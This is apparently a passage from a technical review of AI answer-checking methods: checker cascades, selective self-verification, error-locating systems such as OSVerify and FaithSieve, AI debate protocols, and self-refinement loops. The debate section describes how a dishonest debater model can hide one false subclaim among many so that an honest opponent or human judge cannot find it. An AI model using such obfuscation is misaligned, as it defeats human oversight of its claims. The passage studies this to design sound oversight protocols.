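Do Rosario and Atef's cascade passed 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 alone. Jev alone passed 23.2%, and the cascade keeps Jev's verdict on every claim it does not escalate. The gap between the cascade and GPT-6 was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but a similar gap between the cascade and GPT-6 set to reason for longer remained significant.

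Whether the extra missed errors outweigh the saving depends on their cost and on the false alarms. Based on the study's counts, GPT-6 wrongly rejected 27% of supported claims and Jev 18%. If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm $5, as before, the total cost including fees is about $1,980 with Jev alone and $1,910 with GPT-6 alone. If only 15 of the claims are unsupported, roughly the rate in the investment memos, the totals are about $1,070 with Jev and $1,425 with GPT-6. Fees account for at most $9 of any total. With errors this expensive, the publisher should choose a checker mainly by its error rates rather than its price.

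A stricter cascade misses fewer errors but saves less. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, two cheap models check every claim, and a more expensive model also checks it unless both rate it as supported with high confidence. The cheap models settled 20% of the 29,320 claims and were right on 98.7% of those. This stage missed at most 74 of the 6,488 unsupported claims, but the more expensive model still had to check 80% of all claims.

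Li and colleagues also had to escalate more when Jev was weak. They ran their cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sets, on which Jev trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. They set stricter thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each set. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

No confidence threshold works well if the cheap checker is confidently wrong. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it misjudged 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was more elaborately written, and 7.9% of pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborately written. On general responses with no reference text, Jev agreed with 53.5% of the human labels, yet its average confidence was 0.91. Its confidence on these responses had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. The two OpenAI models tested on the same responses did little better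 than Jev, so escalating to them would have helped little.

Some systems leave uncertain claims undecided instead of passing them to a stronger model. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested a search agent that could answer "uncertain". It did so on 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the rest. A simpler search system using the same model answered all 95 and was right on 97.9%. Both made two errors, so abstaining did not reduce the number of errors and left six claims for someone else to check.

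### Checking an answer or thinking longer at the start

False alarms do more damage when the checker can rewrite the answer, because it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, studied when a model should check its own reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first solved a problem within a limit of 4,096 tokens. A separate classifier, the gate, then predicted whether a second call to the model would correct the answer. If the gate predicted a correction, the same model devised at least two checks, such as substituting the answer into the equations, and changed the answer only if a check failed.

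The gate was trained on 2,000 mathematics problems, then applied unchanged to MATH500 (500 harder competition-style problems) and GSM8K (1,319 school word problems). The baselines were checking every answer and simply raising the first attempt's limit to 8,192 tokens.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Answers checked | Tokens per problem | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | First attempt only | 59.0% | 0% | 4,313 | 0% |
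| MATH500 | Check every answer | 75.5% | 100% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| MATH500 | Check selected answers | 76.3% | 48.2% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| MATH500 | Longer first attempt | 76.0% | 0% | 5,124 | 0% |
| GSM8K | First attempt only | 93.4% | 0% | 1,180 | 0% |
| GSM8K | Check every answer | 93.4% | 100% | 2,932 | 1.25% |
| GSM8K | Check selected answers | 94.5% | 3.0% | 1,335 | 0% |
| GSM8K | Longer first attempt | 94.5% | 0% | 1,157 | 0% |

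Selective checking did at least as well as checking everything, and it more than halved the number of right answers that the second call made wrong. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy by a point while checking 3% of the answers. But a longer first attempt was about as accurate on both tests and used fewer tokens (28% fewer on MATH500). On GSM8K, raising the token limit for the first attempt reduced the average number of tokens used, because fewer attempts hit the limit and needed an extra call to produce an answer.

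The gate seems to have mostly detected unfinished work. On MATH500, 45% of the first attempts hit the token limit. On GSM8K only 38 attempts did, and checking them raised their accuracy from 16% to 53%. For the other 1,281 GSM8K attempts, which had finished normally, checking everything lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%, and selective checking left it unchanged. A simple gate that used features such as the token count and whether the model had finished did nearly as well as gates built on language models. Dip and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the gate detects errors of meaning. A complete, fluent solution with a wrong answer would probably pass unchecked.

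On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3% when the model checked every answer. Judging from the paper's figures, the model spoiled more than three right answers for each wrong one it corrected. Taking the most common of five answers raised accuracy to 78.4% but used about five times as many tokens as a single attempt. The paper gives no result for selective checking on this test.

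A developer should therefore compare selective checking with both checking everything and improving the first attempt. The result might differ for a stronger model that rarely runs out of tokens, since the longer token limit would fix fewer failures.

### Choosing how thoroughly to check

A system can vary how thoroughly it checks each answer. *BudgetVerify*, the system for financial questions, has three tiers: no check, a light check and a heavy check. The light check treats the answer as correct by default and changes it only to fix an obvious slip, such as a miscopied number. The heavy check solves the problem again without access to the original answer, does the arithmetic with a calculator, and compares the two answers.

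To train the system that chooses a tier, called the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three tiers on past questions and recorded which gave the right answer and how many tokens each used. For each question, the best tier is the one that maximises

correctness − λ × cost

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ sets the price of computation. Suppose the original answer is wrong, only the heavy check corrects it, and the light and heavy checks cost 1 and 4 units. At λ = 0.1, the heavy check scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the light check −0.1 and no check 0, so the heavy check is best. At λ = 0.3, the heavy check scores −0.2 and skipping is best, although the published answer will be wrong.

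The router then learns to predict the best tier from information available before any check, such as the number of time periods in the question, the size of the table, and whether the generator gave a formula without listing the numbers it used. Some of these features suggest a particular kind of mistake, so they could flag an error even in a confidently stated answer.

Across six models, moderate checking brought most of the gain in accuracy, and further checking added less and less. Weaker models had more to gain because a checker could catch more of their errors. The paper's curves show only the routers that did best on the test questions, so they look somewhat better than the results of a single router chosen in advance would. The method offers no guarantee about accuracy or spending on new questions.

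Before any checking begins, *ElementCheck* (2026) routes sentences by complexity instead of splitting every one into claims. Its routing achieved competitive accuracy and used no extra language-model tokens.

### Adjusting the budget as answers arrive

A router trained on last year's questions may perform poorly on this year's. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) addresses this with a cascade that adjusts itself as it runs. The paper proves that the best policy for a single lightweight checker uses two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a reliable but resource-intensive checker. The paper's algorithm controls both false acceptances and false rejections without assumptions about the questions, the generator or the lightweight checker.

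*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends this to several cheap checkers with different costs. For each answer, the system picks one checker at random, favouring those that have been cheap and agreed with the expensive checker. It combines that checker's score with the share of the generator's other attempts that gave the same answer, then compares the result with the checker's two thresholds.

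Suppose the target is to accept no more than 20% of wrong answers. Each time the expensive checker finds that an answer was wrong, the upper threshold rises by 0.8 of a step if the system had accepted the answer and falls by 0.2 of a step if it had not. These movements cancel out when the system accepts exactly 20% of wrong answers. The lower threshold works the same way for right answers that the system rejects.

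These adjustments need evidence about accepted answers, which would normally receive no further check. The system therefore sends a small random share of them to the expensive checker. If it audits 5% of accepted answers, it counts each error it finds 20 times to account for errors in the answers it did not audit.

Audits of this kind would also help the publisher that estimated p at 1% when the true value was 20%. If it spent $10 to check 20 of the skipped claims at random, a check that detects 80% of errors would catch about three on average. The probability of catching at least one would be 97%. If p were really 1%, the average would be only 0.16. The publisher would have to examine each rejection to rule out false alarms, but several genuine errors among the 20 claims would be strong evidence that its estimates were too low.

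Hajihashemi and Shen prove two guarantees. The first is that, with high probability, the rates of false acceptance and false rejection stay below their targets plus a margin, which shrinks as each checker handles more answers. This holds even if the questions change over time. The second guarantee compares the system with the single cheap checker that would have scored best in hindsight, on a score that combines cost and agreement with the expensive checker. The system's expected total shortfall grows no faster than the square root of the number of answers, so with four times as many answers, the bound on the average shortfall halves. Rarer audits loosen this bound. The guarantee is also weak if every cheap checker is poor, because it only compares the system with the best of them.

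They tested the system on four sets of problems, using two small Qwen models as the cheap checkers, at 10% and 20% of the cost of the expensive one. On mathematics problems, the system accepted 16% of wrong answers and rejected 19% of right ones, within its targets of 20%. The earlier single-checker method accepted 77% of wrong answers with one model and 58% with the other, at a slightly higher total cost. That method also has a guarantee, so the margin such a guarantee allows can evidently be large over a few hundred problems.

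The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from switching between checkers, because the new system also used agreement between the generator's attempts, a signal that is likely to fail on self-consistent errors. On two of the four sets, including the mathematics problems, the expensive checker was GPT-4o, and the researchers treated its verdicts as the truth. A wrong answer that GPT-4o accepted would therefore have counted as correct in the threshold adjustments and the reported error rates.

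## Finding the faulty step in an argument

When one claim in a list is false, the others can still be true. The steps of an argument depend on one another, so a single bad step can ruin the conclusion. Suppose the market report forecasts a port operator's earnings as follows:

1. The operator's revenue last year was $200 million.
2. Revenue will grow at the same rate as exports, 12%, to $224 million.
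3. The operator keeps 10% of revenue as profit, so profit will be $22.4 million.
4. It has 10 million shares, so it will earn $2.24 per share.

If exports are really growing at 7%, revenue will be $214 million and earnings $2.14 per share. The arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 is correct, but both results are wrong because they depend on step 2. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the same pattern in proofs. After one wrong assertion, the later steps can each be valid even though the proof as a whole is unsound, with no visible sign of the error.

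A checker therefore has to find one bad step among many routine ones. In most studies, it looks for the earliest bad step. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 5.5 graded solutions under the rule that correct reasoning from an earlier wrong result is not an error. In CLR, the target was instead the claims on which the answer most depends. But the earliest error is not always the most visible. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a checker working through the steps in order may first object where the consequences of an error appear. An analyst who finds $2.24 implausibly high might object to step 4, and the writer would then recheck a correct division.

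### Finding a mistake and correcting it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested error finding and error correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of simple puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five kinds, annotators without special expertise marked the first mistake, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4 was the best of the five models tested, but it correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

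To test correction, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake. The model wrote a different version of that step and completed the solution from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when a program chose the step at random. It also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. More detail about the mistake may help more. In *MMErroR* (2026), a test of models that read images and text, marking the faulty step improved correction modestly, and naming the type of error improved it further.

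Tyen and colleagues also found that judging each step separately, rather than reading the whole solution, raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39.8% to 52.9%. Across the models, however, step-by-step checking produced more false alarms on solutions without mistakes. As with split claims, each extra judgement is another chance to reject something correct.

An obvious remedy is to give the checker a reference solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, using 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder ones. Six models looked for the first error in three conditions: without a reference solution, with one, and with a version of it that the model had rewritten to follow the student's method. The table gives results for three of the models, as the share of solutions in which each model identified the exact step.

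| Model | Grade school: no reference | With reference | With rewritten reference | Harder: no reference | With reference | With rewritten reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The better models missed the first error in more than a third of the easy cases and about half of the hard ones, even when given the full solution. A reference solution is often hard to match to a student's work. In one example, the student took six steps and the reference solution took three, and no intermediate values matched until the student's fourth step.

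Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised for solving problems, did worst. In one case it copied the student's mistake into its "corrected" version, then made further false deductions to reach the reference answer. It got the same step right when solving the problem on its own. Across the six models, skill at solving problems was only weakly related to skill at finding the error in someone else's attempt. When an error came from misreading the question, the models also tended to place it much later than it occurred, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* would suggest.

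### How well 2026 models locate errors

Finding the faulty step is still difficult for newer models when the errors come from strong models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Physicists and a debate between two models supplied labels for the 237 solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing which labels came from the physicists and which from the debate. In the final labels, 107 solutions contained an error, and 24 of those still reached the correct answer.

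Eight models then looked for the first false step. On average they named the exact step in 26% of the faulty solutions, or 38% when they also received the correct final answer. The models ranged from older open ones to Claude Fable 5, so the average probably understates what the best models can do. Without the answer, Fable 5 was the best at detecting that an error existed, flagging 73% of the faulty solutions and only 4% of the sound ones.

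Requiring an exact match is also strict, because people disagree about where an error begins. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all named the same step, the checkers matched it an average of 38% of the time without the answer and 63% with it. Ambiguous labels therefore explain some of the failures, but far from all.

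Much of the benefit of knowing the answer came from comparing conclusions. With the answer, the checkers flagged 30 percentage points more of the wrong-answer solutions, but they did not detectably improve on the 24 faulty solutions with correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a program that only compared final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888. Such a program could not locate any error, but its score would be higher than both Fable 5's 0.844 without the answer and the eight checkers' average of 0.796 with it.

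The researchers then told seven of the checkers that a solution's own wrong answer was known to be correct. In 177 cases, a checker had named the exact faulty step without seeing an answer. The checkers accepted the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, and in 2 when given the true one. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions unaided and 19% after seeing the false answer. A checker could easily be given a false answer by accident, since 16 of the 99 benchmark questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely had a defective reference answer.

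Results are better for proofs by an older model. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected proofs that GPT-4o had written for 350 olympiad and 200 university problems, and experts marked the first error in each faulty proof. GPT-5.4 correctly identified the first faulty step, or that there was none, in 72.3% of the olympiad proofs and 75.0% of the university proofs. FaithSieve, which adds local splitting and formal checks to the same model, raised these figures to 81.4% and 84.5%. Yeadon and colleagues' location figures cover only faulty solutions, and the two studies used different subjects and checkers, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the generator alone.

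FaithSieve explicitly chooses which parts of an argument to check. It splits each written step into smaller transitions, and a model scores how suspicious each one is from 0 to 1. The system starts from the earliest transition that scores above 0.6, even if a later one scores higher, and includes a few transitions before it. It turns each selected transition into a precise statement and checks purely numerical claims with a calculator program. It checks the rest using Lean, a programming language whose proofs can be verified by software.

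Lean can verify something other than the step in question. If a proof argues that a implies b and b implies c, a strong prover may show directly that a implies c and never test the false claim about b. The translation into Lean can also drop an assumption or reverse an implication. FaithSieve therefore scores how faithfully each Lean statement matches the original and ignores the evidence if the match is poor. When Wang and colleagues relaxed that requirement, accuracy on the olympiad set fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 alone. Without the local splitting, accuracy fell to 60.9%. Small models gained most from the full system. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 53.7% to 74.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 alone.

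### OSVerify

Judging a named error is a narrower task than searching a whole argument for one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, which is built around this difference. It is meant for research problems where AI produces many candidate solutions, few are valid, and an expert must review whatever the checker passes. The checker should therefore reject as many invalid solutions as it can while keeping its false rejection rate below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

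The system works in four stages:

1. A model splits the solution into two consecutive parts at a suitable boundary, then splits each part again. With the usual depth of two, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole, two halves and four quarters. It stops early if a piece is too simple to divide.
2. For each piece, a proposer reads the problem and the full solution, concentrates on that piece, and lists possible errors. Each entry identifies a claim or step and explains how the error could invalidate the solution.
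3. A validator judges each proposed error separately as not real, minor or substantial. It does so 16 times, and the share of "substantial" verdicts is the error's score.
4. The solution's score is the highest score of any proposed error. The system rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

In symbols, the score of solution y to problem x is

s(x, y) = max over e of P(validator calls e substantial)

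where e ranges over the proposed errors. Suppose the proposer lists three errors, and the validator calls them substantial 2, 5 and 15 times out of 16. The score is 15/16, or 0.94, and a threshold of 0.9 leads to rejection. The average of the three would be only 0.46, but one real error is enough to sink a proof. The drawback of a maximum is that every invented error gives the system another chance to reject a valid solution, so the validator has to be good at dismissing them.

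Nie and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on research-level problems. Its AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged named errors. The two figures use different labels, since humans decided which solutions were valid but GPT-6 Astra decided which proposed errors were substantial. The higher figure also leaves out errors that the proposer never listed, so it measures only how well the model checks a named error, not how well the proposer selects errors to check.

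The practical benefit depends on how much expert time the system saves. Let v be the share of candidates that are valid, d the share of invalid ones that the checker rejects, and f the false rejection rate. The expert then has to review, for each valid solution that gets through,

1 + (1 − v)(1 − d) / (v(1 − f))

candidates. The 1 is the valid solution itself, and the rest are invalid candidates that passed. If 5% of candidates are valid and f is 5%, the formula becomes 1 + 20(1 − d). The table applies it to the shares of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected at that limit. The baseline, voting, asked the model for a verdict on the whole solution 16 times and rejected solutions with enough negative votes.

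| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems): invalid solutions rejected | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Reviews per valid solution | 13.3 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems): invalid solutions rejected | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Reviews per valid solution | 7.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems): invalid solutions rejected | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
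| Reviews per valid solution | 13.8 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

The saving is large because valid solutions are rare in this example. If half the candidates were valid, the Putnam100 figures would be about 1.6 reviews with voting and 1.1 with the trained validator, so few experts would notice the difference.

On Putnam100, more computation did not help voting, which rejected about 40% of invalid solutions with either 16 or 64 votes. With roughly 128,000 tokens per solution, voting rejected 41%, OSVerify 86% and its trained version 95%. The researchers chose the settings for these results because they performed best on the same solutions.

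The main table has a similar bias, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the test solutions. They also ran a fairer test, setting the threshold using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems. At a 5% target, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no solutions, because even a unanimous vote against a solution was not strong enough evidence to meet the target.

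Each of the three test sets contains only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows just one or two false rejections. In Putnam100, the valid solutions are official ones, while language models wrote the invalid ones. A checker could therefore do well partly by recognising the style, which is one reason to give more weight to the smaller gains on FirstProof-Eval. The researchers used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, so these results don't show how much a frontier model would gain.

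OSVerify still misses any error that the proposer never lists. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator was already close to the limit set by what the proposer could find, so training it could add little.

### Errors found and errors invented

A critic can find more errors just by raising more objections. In Yeadon and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97% of the faulty solutions, more than any other checker, but it also flagged 92% of the sound ones. Training is meant to help a critic find more real errors without raising more false alarms.

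OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early trained critic that pointed out bugs in code. It helped people find flaws but left the final decision to them, as Nie and colleagues also do. Later work applied the idea to proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) includes a verifier trained to identify problems in them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The second critic serves much the same purpose as OSVerify's validator, which is to catch flaws that the first critic made up.

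Nie and colleagues trained only the validator. They used 1,687 proposed errors, of which 903 came from valid solutions and therefore counted as invented or minor. The other 784 came from invalid solutions. Proposed errors in invalid solutions can also be false, so the researchers had an untrained validator with access to a reference answer judge each one five times, and kept those it judged substantial at least three times. During training, the validator received a reward when its verdict matched the label. Without the filter on invalid solutions, the trained system would have rejected 84.8% of invalid solutions on Putnam100 instead of 89.6%.

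Training reduced the trade-off between keeping valid solutions and rejecting invalid ones. On FirstProof-Eval, relaxing the limit on false rejections from 0% to 10% raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 30% to 49% with voting, from 50% to 61% with OSVerify, and from 58% to 63% with the trained validator. A user of the trained validator can therefore keep every valid solution and still reject almost as many invalid ones, at least on the 35 valid solutions in this set.

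Outside benchmarks, no one has a complete list of the errors, so researchers can usually measure only how many reported errors are real. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a checker based on GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Experts reviewed 316 of its reports and found that 263 (83%) were real mistakes. That percentage doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 83 published papers with 91 known errors serious enough to prompt an erratum or retraction. The models it tested, including OpenAI's o3, struggled to find them.

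Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with frontier models on research papers, and the strength of the confirmation varies:

- In 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, the system reported at least one nontrivial mistake in every paper. Human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real. The main conclusions held after revision.
- In other papers, either submitted to leading journals or already published, the original authors confirmed errors and revised their work. The study gives no count of these papers or errors.
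- In a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years, it found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. One of OSVerify's developers, Shurui Liu, is also an author of that proof.

These cases show that the system can find errors that other reviewers overlook, but the study does not report how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss, so it is unclear how much work the system takes to use.

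### Debate as a way to choose the step

Someone still has to decide whether a critic's report is correct. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue over an answer until the dispute is narrow enough for a person to settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large code change. One model, the writer, writes the code, and another, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The human judge now has to check only the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

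Debate is a method of targeting in which an opponent with an incentive to win chooses what to check. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, three rounds of splitting produce 1,000 final claims. The debaters follow one path through them, and the judge is asked about only one final claim.

Debate depends on the opponent knowing which step to challenge. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that no one can find the false one. Both debaters may know that the argument is wrong somewhere. If it has 100 equally plausible subclaims and one is false, an honest opponent who has to pick one will find the flaw 1% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this more than a theoretical worry because it came up unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

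One solution is to require the debater to write out the entire argument in a form that a person can check, but debate was attractive because it avoided that work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the debate so that the opponent never has to locate the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and her opponent, the estimator Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

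In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 subclaims a 99% probability of being true. These probabilities are accurate because exactly one subclaim is false and nobody knows which, so Alice can't reliably name one on which he is too pessimistic. They also allow for one subclaim to be false, which would overturn the argument, so Alice has not established her conclusion. If neither side can find a flaw in the other's position, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this, on average over questions, with not much more computation than Alice uses.

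The method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest Alice whose case needs all 100 subclaims may be in the same position as the dishonest one if she can't show that each is almost certain. The theorem therefore guarantees her a win only if she can find a stable way to split her claim, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust fragile arguments anyway when each part rests on imprecise human judgement. Their first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. A later version corrected it.

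Li, Xun and colleagues developed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim, and Bob either picks a subclaim to dispute or objects that the split is too sensitive to error. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a question support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two-thirds she listed, and his chance of finding a misreported one is

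(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Twenty independent picks would expose her more than 99% of the time. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him object to the split, and Alice loses if he does.

The protocol measures this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If Alice keeps every split at or below ρ, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim after k rounds of splitting is at least 1 in ρ^k. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, while a complete search would cover 99³, or about 970,000, subclaims. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only through questions and answers can do substantially better.

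Debate with these guarantees helps least with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. If a proof needs all 12 of its steps, one false step overturns it and ρ is 12. If only one step is false, a random pick finds it one time in 12, so Bob still needs some idea of which step is wrong. Debate reduces effort the most when a conclusion has several independent lines of support and no single piece of evidence decides it.

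The theorems also assume that the judge answers the final, narrow questions correctly. Experiments with real judges give mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before the debate and found that debate led people, but not weaker models, to correct them. The two findings may be compatible, because the first study measured the quality of the verdicts used as a training signal, and the second measured whether judges changed their minds. In the second study, judges who started with low confidence gained more from debate. Confident judges may have had fewer mistakes to correct, or debate may help least when a judge is confidently wrong.

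## Revising and training on a checker's verdicts

A system can act on a checker's verdict by having a model rewrite the text, or it can use many verdicts as rewards to train the generator. An error that the checker missed remains after a rewrite, and training can make that kind of error more common.

### The self-refinement loop

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it using the criticism. It repeats the last two steps until the criticism contains a stop signal or the model reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the experiments. Each rewriting prompt includes the earlier drafts and criticisms so the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

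Every step after the draft involves targeting. Suppose the market report goes through this loop. If the feedback concerns only the tone of the introduction, the false export figure stays in the report. If the feedback identifies the figure, the model also has to revise the earnings forecast that depends on it. Editing only the criticised sentence would leave the forecast at $2.24 per share. If the model finds nothing to criticise, the loop stops immediately, even if the budget allows more rounds.

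Madaan and colleagues asked for feedback that identifies a concrete phrase and proposes a change to it. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with such feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The difference was much smaller when the task was to make code faster. The model improved 27.5% of programs with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% with none.

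The refinement loop barely helped with mathematics, raising the share of problems GPT-4 solved from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT seldom had anything to rewrite because its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain rose to at least five percentage points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

### Specific questions and outside tools

A system can have the model write questions about its draft instead of asking it for general feedback. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model draft an answer, plan questions to test the draft's facts, answer those questions, and revise the draft. For a list of politicians born in New York, one question was where Hillary Clinton was born. The model answered Chicago and left her out of the final list.

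The method works because a model can often answer a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer text. On one set of list questions, about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. Hiding the draft while the model answered also helped, because a model tends to repeat a mistake that is in its context. The table shows the effect on biographies, scored with FActScore.

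| Method | Facts supported | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions planned and answered in one prompt, with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison of each answer with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough count of the facts the revision removed. Unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported ones fell from about 9.3 to 8.8, so most of the improvement came from deleting unsupported facts.

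The loop tests a claim only if the model plans a question about it, so the choice of questions determines what can be corrected. The wording of the questions also affects accuracy. On a harder set of list questions, 22% of the names in the final lists were right when the model checked them with open questions, compared with 19% when it used yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. Even a well-chosen open question can't expose a self-consistent error.

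Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave the model tools to check its answers, such as Google for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. For factual questions, the model could revise its answer up to three times, and stopped early if two consecutive corrections did not change it. Averaged over three question sets, ChatGPT's F1 score rose from 62.1 to 69.8 with search, but only to 64.4 when the model had to rely on its memory for evidence.

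Gou and colleagues also ran a version that revised only the answers known to be wrong. It scored 74.5, almost five points higher than the ordinary loop, mainly because the ordinary loop also rewrote answers that were already right. No real system has this information about which answers are wrong, but the result shows roughly how much better targeting could add with the same tools and model.

A later system, described in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), writes one question per claim, answers it from documents it already has, and retrieves more only if its confidence in the answer is below a threshold. It tells the user which claims it can't verify. As in a cascade, the system doesn't search further when it is confident in a wrong answer.

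### From prompting to training

By 2024, researchers disagreed about whether models could correct themselves. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed work up to May of that year and concluded that feedback was the bottleneck. They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself in general tasks when its only feedback came from prompting the same model. Chain-of-Verification was an exception, which they explained by the fact that checking a list one item at a time is easier than writing it. Self-correction worked when reliable feedback came from outside the model, such as from running code. It also worked when developers had fine-tuned the model on a large amount of correction data.

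Kamoi and colleagues attributed some of the earlier optimism to unfair comparisons. Some studies gave the system the correct answers. Others, including Self-Refine by their account, started from weak first drafts, which are easy to improve. Comparing a system's draft with its revision is also unfair if the system searches the web only while revising, since it could have searched before writing.

CRITIC includes a test of this last point on three question sets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, ChatGPT scored 50.2 when it searched before answering and 50.0 after CRITIC revised those answers. Revision helped on the other two sets, adding 7 and 12 points to answers that had already used search.

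*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) suggests that the failures occur because a model asked to revise its own answer gets no new information. On tasks with a right answer, the revision therefore behaves much like a second attempt. The study also found that the weakest step varies with the task and the model, so no single step explains the failures.

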